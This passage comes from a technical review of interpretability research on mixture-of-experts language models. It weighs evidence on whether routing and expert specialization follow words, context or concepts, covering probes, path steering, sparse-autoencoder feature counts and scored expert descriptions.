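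Their account of routing, in which similar hidden states get similar scores, has an exact form. Let $P$ be the router's matrix. For two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, the difference in scores is $P(h_i - h_j)$. Let $\Pi$ be the projection that keeps only the directions in which hidden states carry most of their energy. Splitting the difference into the part inside those directions and the rest gives the bound

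$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

where $\|P\Pi\|$ is the most by which the router can stretch a difference. The account holds where the last term is small. Wang and colleagues say that similarity of hidden states is both necessary and sufficient to explain similar use of experts. The bound supports only sufficiency, and the pairs they found with different hidden states but similar scores count against necessity.

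Similar scores can still lead to different experts, because a small change can swap the last expert selected for the first one left out. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert rarely changed, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 percent of tokens.

Explaining expert specialization by the geometry of hidden states leaves open whether experts specialize in words or concepts, because that depends on what the hidden states represent. Two occurrences of the same word have similar hidden states if the layer mainly represents words, while two paraphrases do if it mainly represents meaning.

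Wang and colleagues add a reason why routers may ignore a subject. They write each hidden state in a batch as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and $\xi_i$ differs between them. They show that a load-balancing loss pushes the router towards giving $\mu$ the same effect on every expert's score. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the top-k selection, so $\mu$ would then not affect routing. If a small batch contained only medical text, whatever marks it as medical would be part of $\mu$, and the router would learn to ignore it. This might explain why Qiu and colleagues found so little specialization with small-batch balancing. The derivation assumes small scores and leaves out the prediction error, so Wang and colleagues expect the effect to be only partial in real models.

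### Unrelated prompts, repeated text and generated text

Several of Wang and colleagues' experiments compare whole texts by how often each text uses each expert.

The first experiment compares a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam with a Wikipedia passage on the history of Wimbledon. When gpt-oss-20b processed these texts, its deeper layers used nearly identical experts for both. To see how common this was, Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. Doing this in the last two layers raised the model's prediction error on prompts by less than 10 percent for four topics. The error rose substantially once the text included the model's answers, so the other 20 experts mattered for generation.

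They suspect that gpt-oss-20b prepares the same kind of opening for every answer, and that its last layers already reflect that opening while it processes the prompt. Removing the standard chat formatting reduced the similarity, and ERNIE-4.5, a model without a reasoning phase, did not show a comparable collapse. A researcher who studied only prompts could mistake an expert tied to the format of the answer for a generalist.

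The second experiment repeated each text up to 12 times. With more copies, texts from different domains used increasingly similar experts, and the similarity approached that of texts from the same domain. Repetition does not change a text's subject or the proportions of its words. A router that used only the token type would use each expert at the same frequency after 12 copies as after one, so the rise in similarity is good evidence against purely lexical routing. It is not evidence for conceptual routing, because the concepts did not change either. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to repetition strengthening the component that hidden states share. Shuffling a text also keeps the token types the same while making the context nonsense. It lowered the highest probability that the routers gave to any expert, but this measures the routers' confidence, not which experts they chose.

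In the third experiment, they gave Ling-mini pairs of requests that differed in concept, style or language. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in a pair. While it wrote the answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts did not predict which. Measurements taken on prompts, such as the exam-question counts by Wang, Xu and colleagues, may therefore be a poor guide to expert use in the text a model writes.

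Finally, they ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60 percent of their most-used experts, no more than two solutions to different problems by the same model. Solutions to the same problem by the same model shared clearly more. The writing model's style may therefore matter as much as the problem. But models may also use different methods to solve the same problem, and comparing whole solutions cannot separate style from method.

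### What the router can and cannot use

A router has far fewer rows than a hidden state has dimensions, so it must ignore most of the hidden state. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this fact to split the hidden state exactly into two parts at right angles:

$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad P\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The router-visible part $h^{\text{vis}}$ is the projection of $h$ onto the space spanned by the router's rows, and the router-blind part is the remainder. For example, if two experts have router weights $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the hidden states $(2,1,7)$ and $(2,1,-7)$ both give scores of 2 and 1. The third number cannot affect the choice in this layer, but the selected expert receives it and can use it to change the first two numbers for the next layer. In OLMoE, which has 64 experts and 2,048 hidden dimensions, the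 visible part has at most 64 dimensions, so tokens with very different hidden states can get the same scores.

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, separately on the visible and blind parts in six models. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's first-choice expert with about 99 percent accuracy, but the next layer's with only about 35 percent. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's with about 65 to 75 percent accuracy. Ye and colleagues infer that experts turn blind information into the signal that steers the next layer. Probes on the blind part also predicted the current layer's first choice about 67 percent of the time, although the blind part cannot influence that choice, so a probe can succeed through correlation alone.

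Other probes predicted language, position and token identity, the last only for the 100 most common token types. The blind part carried much more of this information in every layer of all six models, with the largest difference in the middle layers and smaller ones in the first and last. Ye and colleagues conclude that surface features do not drive routing through the core of the network.

The probes alone don't establish that conclusion. In OLMoE, the blind part has about 30 times as many dimensions as the visible part, so it would hold more of almost anything. A fairer comparison would use a random subspace with as many dimensions as the visible part.

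A purely lexical router could also produce the same result. The word router in the earlier four-word example needs to know only whether a token is one of "{" and "return" or one of "the" and "and". That is 1 of the 2 bits that identify the word, and the blind part could hold both bits. The router could then not recover half of the information that identifies the word, even though the word would determine every choice of expert. Whether routing is lexical therefore depends on how much of the choice of expert the word explains.

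### Agreement across layers, and three causes of context sensitivity

Despite their different methods, most of these studies find that routing depends most on the token in early layers and more on context in middle layers. Wang and colleagues' two examples, the widening gap between senses, and Ye and colleagues' probes all fit this pattern. So do the multilingual counts by Chen and colleagues and by Bandarkar and colleagues, in which languages used the most similar experts in the middle layers. In late layers, routing seems to follow what the model is about to write, as Muennighoff and colleagues also found in OLMoE.

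Two results do not fit this pattern. OpenMoE showed strong dependence on token type well past the early layers, and the "bank" example showed little overlap from the first routing step. Differences between the models may explain both results, but so may differences between the measures. For OpenMoE, Xue and colleagues measured how concentrated a token type's occurrences are across experts, whereas the word-sense test measures whether the remaining variation in routing follows the word's sense. In the invented layer above, where context changes one choice in five, the first measure could show strong dependence on token type while the second showed that routing follows sense.

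Routing can be sensitive to context without being sensitive to concepts. In their best-known example, Ye and colleagues plotted the first-choice experts of 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using text that language models had written for the purpose. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and between hours and minutes followed different routes. A lookup table based on the token alone could not produce these differences, because the token is the same in each case. But the three uses also differ in grammar and in their neighbouring tokens. A colon in a time stands between digits, so a router that used only the previous token could recognize it. Antoine and colleagues also found that a token's route predicts its part of speech, so a change of route may reflect a change of grammatical role.

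Position can also interfere, since Xue and colleagues found that neighbouring positions favour similar experts. A cleaner test would hold grammar, position and nearby words fixed and place the clue to the sense further back. For example, "The boat drifted all morning. Then she reached the bank." could be paired with "The loan fell due today. Then she reached the bank." The second sentences are identical, so only the first sentence settles what "bank" means. If the router still sent the two occurrences of "bank" to different experts, it would have to be using information from the first sentence, though perhaps only its topic. The experimenter could check this by comparing the experts chosen for "reached" in the two passages, since its sense hardly changes.

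### Whether a path is a better unit than an expert

Ye and colleagues argue that single experts are polysemantic but that paths are monosemantic. A path is the sequence of top-ranked experts that a token is routed to over several consecutive layers. They traced about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", a Chinese term for blood fats and the Spanish "grasa" (fat).

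Some of this improvement is automatic. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and each added layer can only split existing groups of tokens. Groups therefore tend to become purer as paths get longer, and a group with one token is perfectly monosemantic.

A comparison by Ye and colleagues partly controls for this. In each layer, they sorted the tokens into 32 clusters in three ways: by the visible part alone, by the blind part alone and by the whole hidden state. They then grouped the tokens that stayed together across all nine layers. With each method, at least 95 percent of the sampled groups passed an automatic check for interpretability. Ten tokens from a group included on average 1.1 different token types for the blind part, 1.4 for the whole hidden state and 4.3 for the visible part.

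The visible part therefore groups different words that have something in common, which random assignment of token types would not do. The router may not need context to do this, because a table that assigned "overseas" and its translations to the same experts would produce the same group. The translations show that different words can share a path, and the colons show that one word can take several paths. The evidence for concepts would be stronger if the same words did both, for example if "bank" shared a path with "shore" in river texts and with "lender" in financial ones.

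Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether a token's path through the experts affects what the model does. They recorded the first-choice expert at each layer for a few example tokens, took the most common one in each layer as the target path, and raised those experts' scores while the model generated text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they forced colons from type annotations onto the path of colons in times. Digits rose from 9 to 79 percent of the generated characters, whereas forcing a random path produced 2 percent digits.

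Paths for concepts had a weaker effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts. English religious words became 7.1 times as likely as under a random path, but their total probability rose only from 0.0012 to 0.0083, and the generated text hardly changed. The Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the rise cannot come from repeating the example tokens. But the intervention usually gave the target expert about 96 percent of the layer's weight, while the top-ranked expert normally gets about 42 percent. With the nominal weight set to 42 percent, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as without steering, but the rise on a separate list of religious words was not significant.

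Of nine concepts, religion and money had strong effects, law had a weak one, and the other six had no reliable effect. The "nature" path raised the probability of religious words and lowered that of words about nature, so a path's label can be misleading, as an expert's can. Paths are also harder to use as units than experts. A developer can list a layer's experts and remove one, but cannot list trillions of paths, and removing the experts on one path would disrupt every other path that runs through them.

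Athmaram and colleagues also removed experts that the model had chosen by itself for a concept, one at a time, and compared the result with removing a matched control expert. They found no reliable selective drop in the probability of the concept's words. They suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert, which would favour the path as the unit, but the result would be the same if the expert had no special role in the concept. Removing a whole path, which they leave for future work, could help separate the two explanations.

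## Counting dictionary features per expert

The measurements described so far depend on labels that researchers chose in advance, such as subjects, languages or word senses. A sparse autoencoder can supply labels learned from the model's activations. If each dictionary feature represents one concept, a researcher can count the features an expert handles. An expert with few features, or with many on one theme, would be close to monosemantic.

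Counting features is straightforward when the true features are known. In the toy model of Chaudhari and colleagues, every input is a list of 100 numbers, each one a feature by construction, and the network has to reproduce the list. The network has ten experts with ten hidden dimensions each, and the router picks one expert per input. Across 100 trained models, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no features free of superposition, 387 represented one, 138 two, and 14 three or four. When an expert represented exactly one such feature, the router picked it for 67 percent of inputs containing only that feature, compared with about 10 percent of inputs in general.

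A language model has no such list of features, so researchers have to use the dictionary instead. The count also depends on how they built the dictionary.

### The choices behind a count

Researchers first choose which activations to train the dictionary on. The router takes a hidden state as input, so a dictionary trained on hidden states describes what could lead the router to pick an expert. A dictionary trained on the layer's output describes what the experts produce. Researchers also choose the dictionary's size, when a feature counts as belonging to an expert, and whether several experts may share a feature.

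Lasy and colleagues wanted to explain the router's choices, while Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, wanted to know which expert produces each feature of the output. The two groups' methods differ at almost every step.

| | Lasy and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Where the dictionary was trained | Hidden state before the layer's attention step | Output of the mixture-of-experts layer |
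| Dictionary size | 131,072 (gpt-oss-20b), 32,768 (OLMoE) | 1,048,576 |
| When a feature belongs to an expert | It is among the 20 that best explain the expert's selection | The expert supplies at least 20% of its activation on average |
| Sharing | One expert at most | Up to five experts |
| Main result | The 20 features fall into about 11 of 50 groups | An expert has about 9,200 to 11,400 features on average |

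The average number of features per expert mostly reflects the size of the dictionary. If each of the 1,048,576 features belonged to exactly one of 128 experts, the average would be 8,192 regardless of what the model had learned, and halving the dictionary would halve the average. Zhuo and colleagues found higher averages only because some features belong to more than one expert. Differences between experts in the same layer, and the themes of their features, are more informative than the average.

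### Two hypotheses about specialization

A layer has too few experts for each narrow topic, or micro-domain, to have its own, so some micro-domains share an expert. Lasy and colleagues ask whether those that share one are similar. Under their Domain Specialization Hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are similar, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, so a single domain describes the expert. Under their Superposed Specialization Hypothesis, they are unrelated, so only a list can describe the expert. The hypotheses differ only if there are more micro-domains than experts, because with equal numbers each expert could take one micro-domain, which would fit both.

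One of their two theoretical arguments for superposed specialization is that topics which rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, as described earlier. The hash-layer results of Roller and colleagues fit this at the level of words, since their models did better when similar words went to different experts.

The other argument is that load balancing over small batches pushes the router to spread each subject over all experts. Experiments by Qiu and colleagues directly support this argument but also limit its scope, because balancing over larger batches weakens the pressure. The argument counts against domain experts more than it supports any particular alternative, since a router under the same pressure could satisfy the balancing loss by sorting tokens by word identity.

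### Eleven clusters out of fifty

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues needed to know which features lead the router to pick an expert. They defined the routing margin of expert $i$ as its router score minus the score it has to beat:

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts, and the router selects expert $i$ if the margin is positive. They then estimated how much each active feature $f$ adds to the margin:

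$$c_{if} = z_f \; d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

In this formula, $z_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_f$ is its direction in the space of hidden states, and the gradient $\nabla m_i$ gives the change in the margin for a small change in the hidden state. Suppose a feature for disease names has an activation of 5 and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the margin. Removing the feature would lower the margin by 2, so an expert with a margin of 1 would no longer be selected.

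A feature might add to the margin on nearly every token without deciding anything. The final score therefore subtracts the average contribution on tokens where the router did not select the expert from the average on tokens where it did, with negative contributions set to zero:

$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \text{ selected}] - \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \text{ not selected}]$$

They assigned each feature to at most one expert, preferring the one with the highest score, and kept each expert's top 20 features. A language model described each feature from the passages where the feature was most active. They converted the descriptions into vectors, with similar descriptions close together, and grouped the vectors by k-means into about 50 clusters, choosing the number with a standard measure of cluster separation.

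The result for each expert is the number of clusters that contain at least one of its 20 features. A purely domain-specialized expert should occupy one cluster, and an expert whose features are all unrelated should approach 20. For 20 features drawn at random from 50 clusters of equal size, the expected number is

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

Experts occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, the deepest layers Lasy and colleagues tested in each model. An expert that drew its features at random from only 15 of the 50 clusters would occupy about 11.2. The typical expert therefore covers far more than one domain, but its features are more alike than features chosen at random from all 50 clusters would be. The researchers interpret this as evidence of superposed specialization with some thematic coherence.

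The second half of that reading depends on clusters of equal size, which k-means does not guarantee. If two of the 50 clusters each held a quarter of all features and the other 48 shared the rest equally, 20 random features would occupy about 11 clusters, matching the measured averages. Large clusters are plausible, since many features concern punctuation or word fragments. Shuffling the features among experts and repeating the count would give a baseline with the real cluster sizes.

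The rule against sharing features may push the count in the other direction. Suppose two experts both respond to medical text, and one scores slightly higher on every medical feature. That expert would receive all of them, and the other's top 20 would contain only non-medical features, making it look less medical than it is and probably more varied. The count also weights every feature equally, so an expert with one dominant feature and 19 weak ones would look as mixed as an expert with 20 equally strong ones.

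The gap between 11 and 1 is too large for these problems to explain entirely, so a strict version of the domain hypothesis is unlikely in the two layers. But a high cluster count does not show that an expert specializes in concepts of any kind. If a hash layer assigned token types to experts at random, each expert's features would be unrelated and the count would be close to the random baseline. The experts would look extremely superposed, even though routing depended only on the token type. If a router instead assigned words with similar meanings to the same expert, still without using context, the count would be low and the experts would look like domain experts.

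Lasy and colleagues recognize that a high count could also mean inefficient or inexplicable routing. They argue against inefficiency by pointing to good performance, but the hash results weaken that argument. They rule out inexplicability by showing that people can interpret the features that predict routing, but features that stand for single words would also be easy to interpret.

### Features of what an expert writes

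Zhuo and colleagues describe experts that look much more specialized. Their method relies on the fact that a layer's output is a weighted sum of the expert outputs. A dictionary feature is active to the extent that the output points in a certain direction, so its activation splits exactly into one part for each expert plus a constant:

$$f_i = \sum_{j} g_j \,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

Here $g_j$ is the weight the router gives to expert $j$, $u_j$ is the expert's output, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ belong to feature $i$. If two experts contribute 4 and 1 to a feature on some token and the others contribute nothing, their shares are 80 and 20 percent. Zhuo and colleagues ignored negative contributions and averaged the shares over a sample of 1.5 billion tokens. They say an expert "dominates" a feature if its average share is at least 20 percent.

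In layer 30, 62.1 percent of the features had exactly one dominant expert, 23.0 percent had two and 13.6 percent had none. Layers 4 and 46 showed a similar pattern. The number of features per expert in layer 30 ranged from 224 to many thousands, with a median of 7,395. Pairs of experts rarely shared many features. In layer 30, only 20 of the 8,128 pairs had a Jaccard similarity above 0.05.

Contributions might be concentrated merely because the router's weights are. One comparison to test this ranked both within each token. In layer 30, the largest router weight averaged 0.231 and the largest contribution share averaged 0.512. This is limited evidence because the top-ranked expert can differ from token to token. Even if each expert's output pointed towards or away from a feature at random, the ranked shares would be more concentrated than the router weights. Each expert's average share across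 tokens is better evidence, at least for features that occur often. A feature that fires on only a few tokens will nearly always have one or two main contributors, since only eight experts process each token.

A language model then described up to 2,000 features of every expert and judged for four of them whether the descriptions fitted a theme.

| Expert (layer 30) | Theme | Share of its features on the theme | Share among other experts' features |
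|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

An expert with 87 percent of its features on Java would probably occupy few of the clusters in the test by Lasy and colleagues. The two studies examined different models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has two to four times as many experts per layer, so its experts can specialize more narrowly. The studies also measured different things, and a router may pick an expert in many unrelated situations even if the expert's contribution matters mainly in one. The four experts are examples, and Zhuo and colleagues do not give the theme share for the whole layer. Expert 72, another expert they discuss, combines algorithms with exercise and health, as the superposed hypothesis would predict.

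These themes are not necessarily conceptual. The Java expert's features include "Java import statements" and "ButterKnife Android imports". The strings that activate such features rarely occur outside Java, so a router and an expert that recognized only the strings would produce the same result. By contrast, one of expert 72's features fires on the operator "<=" only in the loop condition of a binary search, so it cannot be a plain word detector.

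Sorting the 128 experts of layer 30 by theme gave eleven groups. Three of these, with 36 experts in total, covered the form of the text (such as punctuation, delimiters and encoding errors), languages, and names and identifiers rather than subjects. More than a quarter of the layer may therefore specialize in form more than in content, even when the measure uses features instead of words.

### The four-word corpus with a dictionary

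The invented four-word corpus shows how much the choices matter. As before, the word router sends "{" and "return" to expert A and "the" and "and" to expert B, while the domain router sends all code to A and all prose to B. The table gives the number of features per expert for three perfect dictionaries, in which each feature fires exactly when it should, and two rules for deciding when a feature belongs to an expert.

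| Dictionary | Rule: the expert receives any of the feature's tokens | | Rule: the expert receives more than half of them | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Word router | Domain router | Word router | Domain router |
| One feature per word | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One feature per domain | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One feature per word in each domain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the "any" rule, a dictionary with one feature per word makes the word router's experts more specialized, because each handles two features while each of the domain router's experts handles all four. With one feature per domain, the ranking reverses. With a finer dictionary, which has separate features for "return" in code and "return" in prose, the routers tie. Under the stricter rule they tie with every dictionary, because the domain router also sends most occurrences of "{" to A. The 20 percent threshold that Zhuo and colleagues used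 would exactly equal the share of each word's occurrences that come from its minority domain in this corpus.

Every row of the table is correct. Researchers who train a dictionary do not choose whether its features will represent words, domains or combinations of the two, so a feature count alone is not enough to distinguish the two routers.

The finest dictionary does contain the information needed to tell the two routers apart. The features for "return" in code and "return" in prose belong to the same expert under the word router and to different experts under the domain router. A useful statistic would therefore measure how often features that fire on the same word in different contexts share an expert.

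### Features that stand for words

Real dictionaries contain many features that respond mainly to particular words. Lasy and colleagues list five features that predict the selection of one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. One fires on "bruis" and its variants along with fragments such as "blister" and "abras", another on "diode", "resistor" and "rectifier", and a third on the last pieces of brand names and technical terms. A table that sent a short list of token types to the expert would produce the same features, descriptions and entry in the cluster count, even though the descriptions of the first two, "physical trauma terms" and "electronic component names", sound like concepts.

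*A peek inside the black box part 1*, a small self-published study on the forum LessWrong, found the same gap between label and behaviour. It identified a specialist feature for each of seven categories of text at every layer it examined. But on individual tokens, these features detected syntactic or symbolic patterns, not the topics of the texts.

Researchers can measure how closely a feature is tied to words. For a feature that fires on "diode", they can collect every occurrence of "diode" and record how often the feature is active. If it is nearly always active, it gives no information beyond the token type. If it is active in circuit diagrams but inactive in a list of English nouns, it carries information from the context. Researchers could then report each expert's word features and context features as separate counts.

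Lasy and colleagues tested the role of words in another way, by predicting the router's choices. One predictor was a table of the experts that each token type most often went to, another used the current and previous tokens, and a third applied a simple classifier for each expert to the active dictionary features. They scored each predictor by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted selections that were right) and recall (the share of actual selections that were predicted), averaged over experts. For an expert that processes one token in eight, always predicting "selected" would score 0.22.

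| Model and layer | Current token | Current and previous token | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 11 | 0.564 | 0.633 | 0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.569 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.702 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.730 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.439 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.789 |

In OLMoE, the word alone scores about three quarters as high as the features, so routing there is still largely lexical even in a late layer. In gpt-oss-20b, the word does nearly as well as the features in layer 4 but much worse in layer 12, which agrees with the experiments on context. The results for the middle and late layers of gpt-oss-20b are hard to explain if routing depends only on the current word.

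The comparison is still limited evidence about concepts, because the features can also encode the position, grammar and neighbouring words contained in a hidden state. The table of token types is also a weak baseline because it has little data for rare words, whereas a feature shared by many rare words can be learned from all of them. A stronger lexical predictor would use the model's input embedding for each token, which would let it treat similar words alike without seeing any context.

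They also kept only some of each token's active features and zeroed the rest. With one feature kept, the score in gpt-oss-20b was between 0.089 and 0.280, below the word table's score in every layer, and it generally rose as they kept more. They take the rise as consistent with polysemantic experts. The score would also rise if an expert were monosemantic but its one domain were spread over many dictionary features, or if routing were lexical and the dictionary needed several features to identify a word.

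### An index followed through training

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses dictionary features to compute a single score for a model, the Semantic Specialization Index. According to its abstract, specialization rises and falls during training and does not keep growing as models get better at predicting text. The paper suggests there may be an optimal degree of specialization.

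If a higher index does not always accompany a better model, developers could not use the index as a simple target. Its interpretation depends on what the features represent. A router may sort tokens by word early in training and by context later. An index that counted word features as semantic could then fall while conceptual specialization rose. The index could also fall if researchers trained a new dictionary for each checkpoint and the later dictionaries divided the text differently.

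*Output Dilution* (2026) found no expert specialization in OLMoE during training. It trained a classifier on each of the model's 1,024 experts to detect moral content, at 11 checkpoints. After 0.4 percent of training, the classifiers in the best layer averaged 92.1 percent accuracy. The Gini coefficient of accuracy across that layer's experts was between 0.012 and 0.018 at every checkpoint, and the ranking of experts was noise. These results are compatible with the index because the classifiers tested only one theme and only whether an expert carries information about it. Many experts can carry information about morality even if the router sends each of them a different kind of text.

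### How the dictionary itself shapes the count

A larger dictionary often divides a feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A feature for names of diseases may become separate features for infections, cancers and injuries. If an expert handles all three, its count rises from one to three, although the model is the same. Clustering the descriptions reduces the problem, since the three would probably fall into one cluster. But the cluster count can then be too low, because near-copies of one feature can fill several of an expert's 20 places and leave fewer for its other topics. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b had four times as many features as the one for OLMoE, so their similar cluster counts are not strictly comparable.

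In absorption, a related fault, a general feature for diseases may stop firing on "tumour" because a more specific feature for that word fires instead. An expert that received only tumour-related text would then appear unrelated to the general feature. Zhuo and colleagues list both faults among the limitations of their method.

A dictionary also leaves out part of the activations. The gpt-oss-20b dictionary for layer 16 failed to reconstruct 19 percent of the variance, and the OLMoE dictionary for layer 15, the layer with 10.8 clusters per expert, missed 22 percent. In the gpt-oss-20b layer, dictionary features predicted routing with an F1 of 0.439, while a classifier that read the same number of raw neurons reached 0.559. If the router relies on what is missing, the 20 selected features may not be the ones that matter most.

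A dictionary can be faithful and have readable features without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automatic scoring method rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This is plausibly because a random network still gives each token type its own starting vector, so the hidden states carry the token's identity and a dictionary can learn features that fire on particular words.

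Even a random router gives similar scores to similar hidden states. It would therefore send many occurrences of a word to the same experts, and a researcher could count readable features for each of them. Running the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of a feature count is due to training. A cluster count of 11, for example, would mean more if the random copy's count were clearly different.

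In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries use different features for different senses of the same word. They found that the dictionaries with the best trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features did not necessarily separate senses better. The usual quality measures are therefore a poor guide for choosing a dictionary to study experts. A dictionary with one feature for "bank" in all its senses would hide any difference between an expert that specializes in finance and one that specializes in the word "bank".

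Researchers could run this test on a dictionary before counting its features, but dropping every feature that fails would go too far. A word such as "infarction" has only one sense, so a feature for it may fail the test and still belong to an expert on heart disease. For such words, researchers would have to check whether the expert's other features cover the same illness in plain language, such as "heart attack" or "her chest tightened".

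## Written descriptions of experts, and tests of what experts do

Someone still has to interpret word counts and dictionary features to say in plain language what an expert handles, and researchers now give much of this work to language models. One model, the explainer, reads passages in which an expert was active and writes a description. Another model, the scorer, uses the description to predict in which new passages the expert is active. If the predictions are good, the description captures something about when the expert is active. But the description may still present a set of words as a concept, and it does not show how much the expert affects the mixture-of-experts model's output. Researchers have to trace or remove the expert's output to find that out.

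### Two ways to score a description

Herbst and colleagues took one passage of 32 tokens from each of many documents, about two million tokens in all. For each expert $i$, they ranked the passages by the largest value that any token $x$ in the passage gave to

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$$

where $g_i$ is the router's weight for the expert and $E_i$ is the expert's output. This product measures how far the expert moves the hidden state, so an expert that the router selects but that does almost nothing ranks low. They kept the top 40 passages for each expert. The explainer read 20 of them, together with the tokens that the expert promoted most, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The scorer then judged 10 more of the 40 passages, mixed with 10 passages in which other experts from the same layer were active. They labelled all experts in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5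 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

Lasy and colleagues started from the 45 dictionary features that best explained when the router selected an expert. For each feature, the explainer received passages in which the feature was active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. The explainer then wrote a paragraph about the expert that could cover several unrelated uses. The scorer judged 15 passages with at least one token routed to the expert and 85 with none. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE.

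These scores need different baselines. Let $p$ be the share of test passages in which the expert is active. A scorer that always answers "active" finds every positive passage, so its recall is 1 and its precision is $p$. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1}$$

which is 0.67 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.26 for $p = 0.15$. An F1 of 0.49 in the second setting could thus represent more skill than an F1 of 0.67 in the first, which takes no skill at all.

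The balance of positive and negative passages also affects the F1 of good descriptions. Suppose a scorer recognizes 8 of 10 positive passages and wrongly accepts 2 of 10 negative ones, for an F1 of 0.8. With the same error rates on 15 positive and 85 negative passages, it would recognize 12 positives and wrongly accept 17 negatives, and its F1 would fall to 0.55. Conversely, the descriptions by Lasy and colleagues averaged 0.47 precision and 0.64 recall in one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, and the same error rates on a balanced set would give an F1 of roughly 0.72.

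Lasy and colleagues also used their own test to evaluate Herbst and colleagues' method with its original explainer prompt. The method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, only slightly above the baseline of 0.26. For 19 percent of OLMoE's experts, the label was so narrow that it scored exactly 0, so the other labels averaged about 0.38.

The change in balance explains only part of the drop from above 0.8 to 0.31. Another cause is that the two tests measure different things. Herbst and colleagues tested labels on passages where the expert's output was unusually large, whereas Lasy and colleagues used any passage where the router selected the expert. The 40 passages per expert are about 0.06 percent of the 62,500 in the sample and contain at most 1,280 tokens, compared with the 250,000 that an OLMoE expert with an even load would receive. A label can be right about those passages and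 wrong about nearly everything else the expert processes. The first test is reasonable for studying what an expert does when its output is largest, but the second is closer to testing whether one concept explains the router's decisions.

The second test also has a weakness. Lasy and colleagues made 15 percent of the passages positive because each expert receives about 12.5 percent of tokens, but a passage contains many tokens. If an expert received each token independently with a probability of 12.5 percent, it would receive none of the tokens in a 32-token passage only about 1.4 percent of the time. The 85 negative passages may therefore be unusual text, such as passages entirely in one foreign script, and easier to recognize than ordinary text.

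They also compared the scorer with two human raters on 150 passages for 25 experts. The raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time, and the scorer agreed with them 86 percent of the time. This supports using a language model in place of a human rater. But the raters and the scorer applied the same descriptions, so their agreement is not evidence that a description identifies what causes the expert to be selected.

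### What a list of words can predict

A description that mentions medicine may score well only because the expert receives medical words. To measure how well words alone predict when an expert is selected, Lasy and colleagues listed the 100 token types that most often occurred with each expert's selection. Their baseline labels a passage "active" if any highlighted token is on the list. In positive passages the highlighted tokens are the ones routed to the expert, and in negative passages they are random. A second baseline adds the previous token. They also had a language model turn the words or word pairs into a written description.

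| What the prediction uses | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of 100 words | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Word pairs | 0.31 | |
| Description written from the words | 0.35 | |
| Description written from the word pairs | 0.42 | |
| Description written from whole passages | 0.42 | |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description written from dictionary features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

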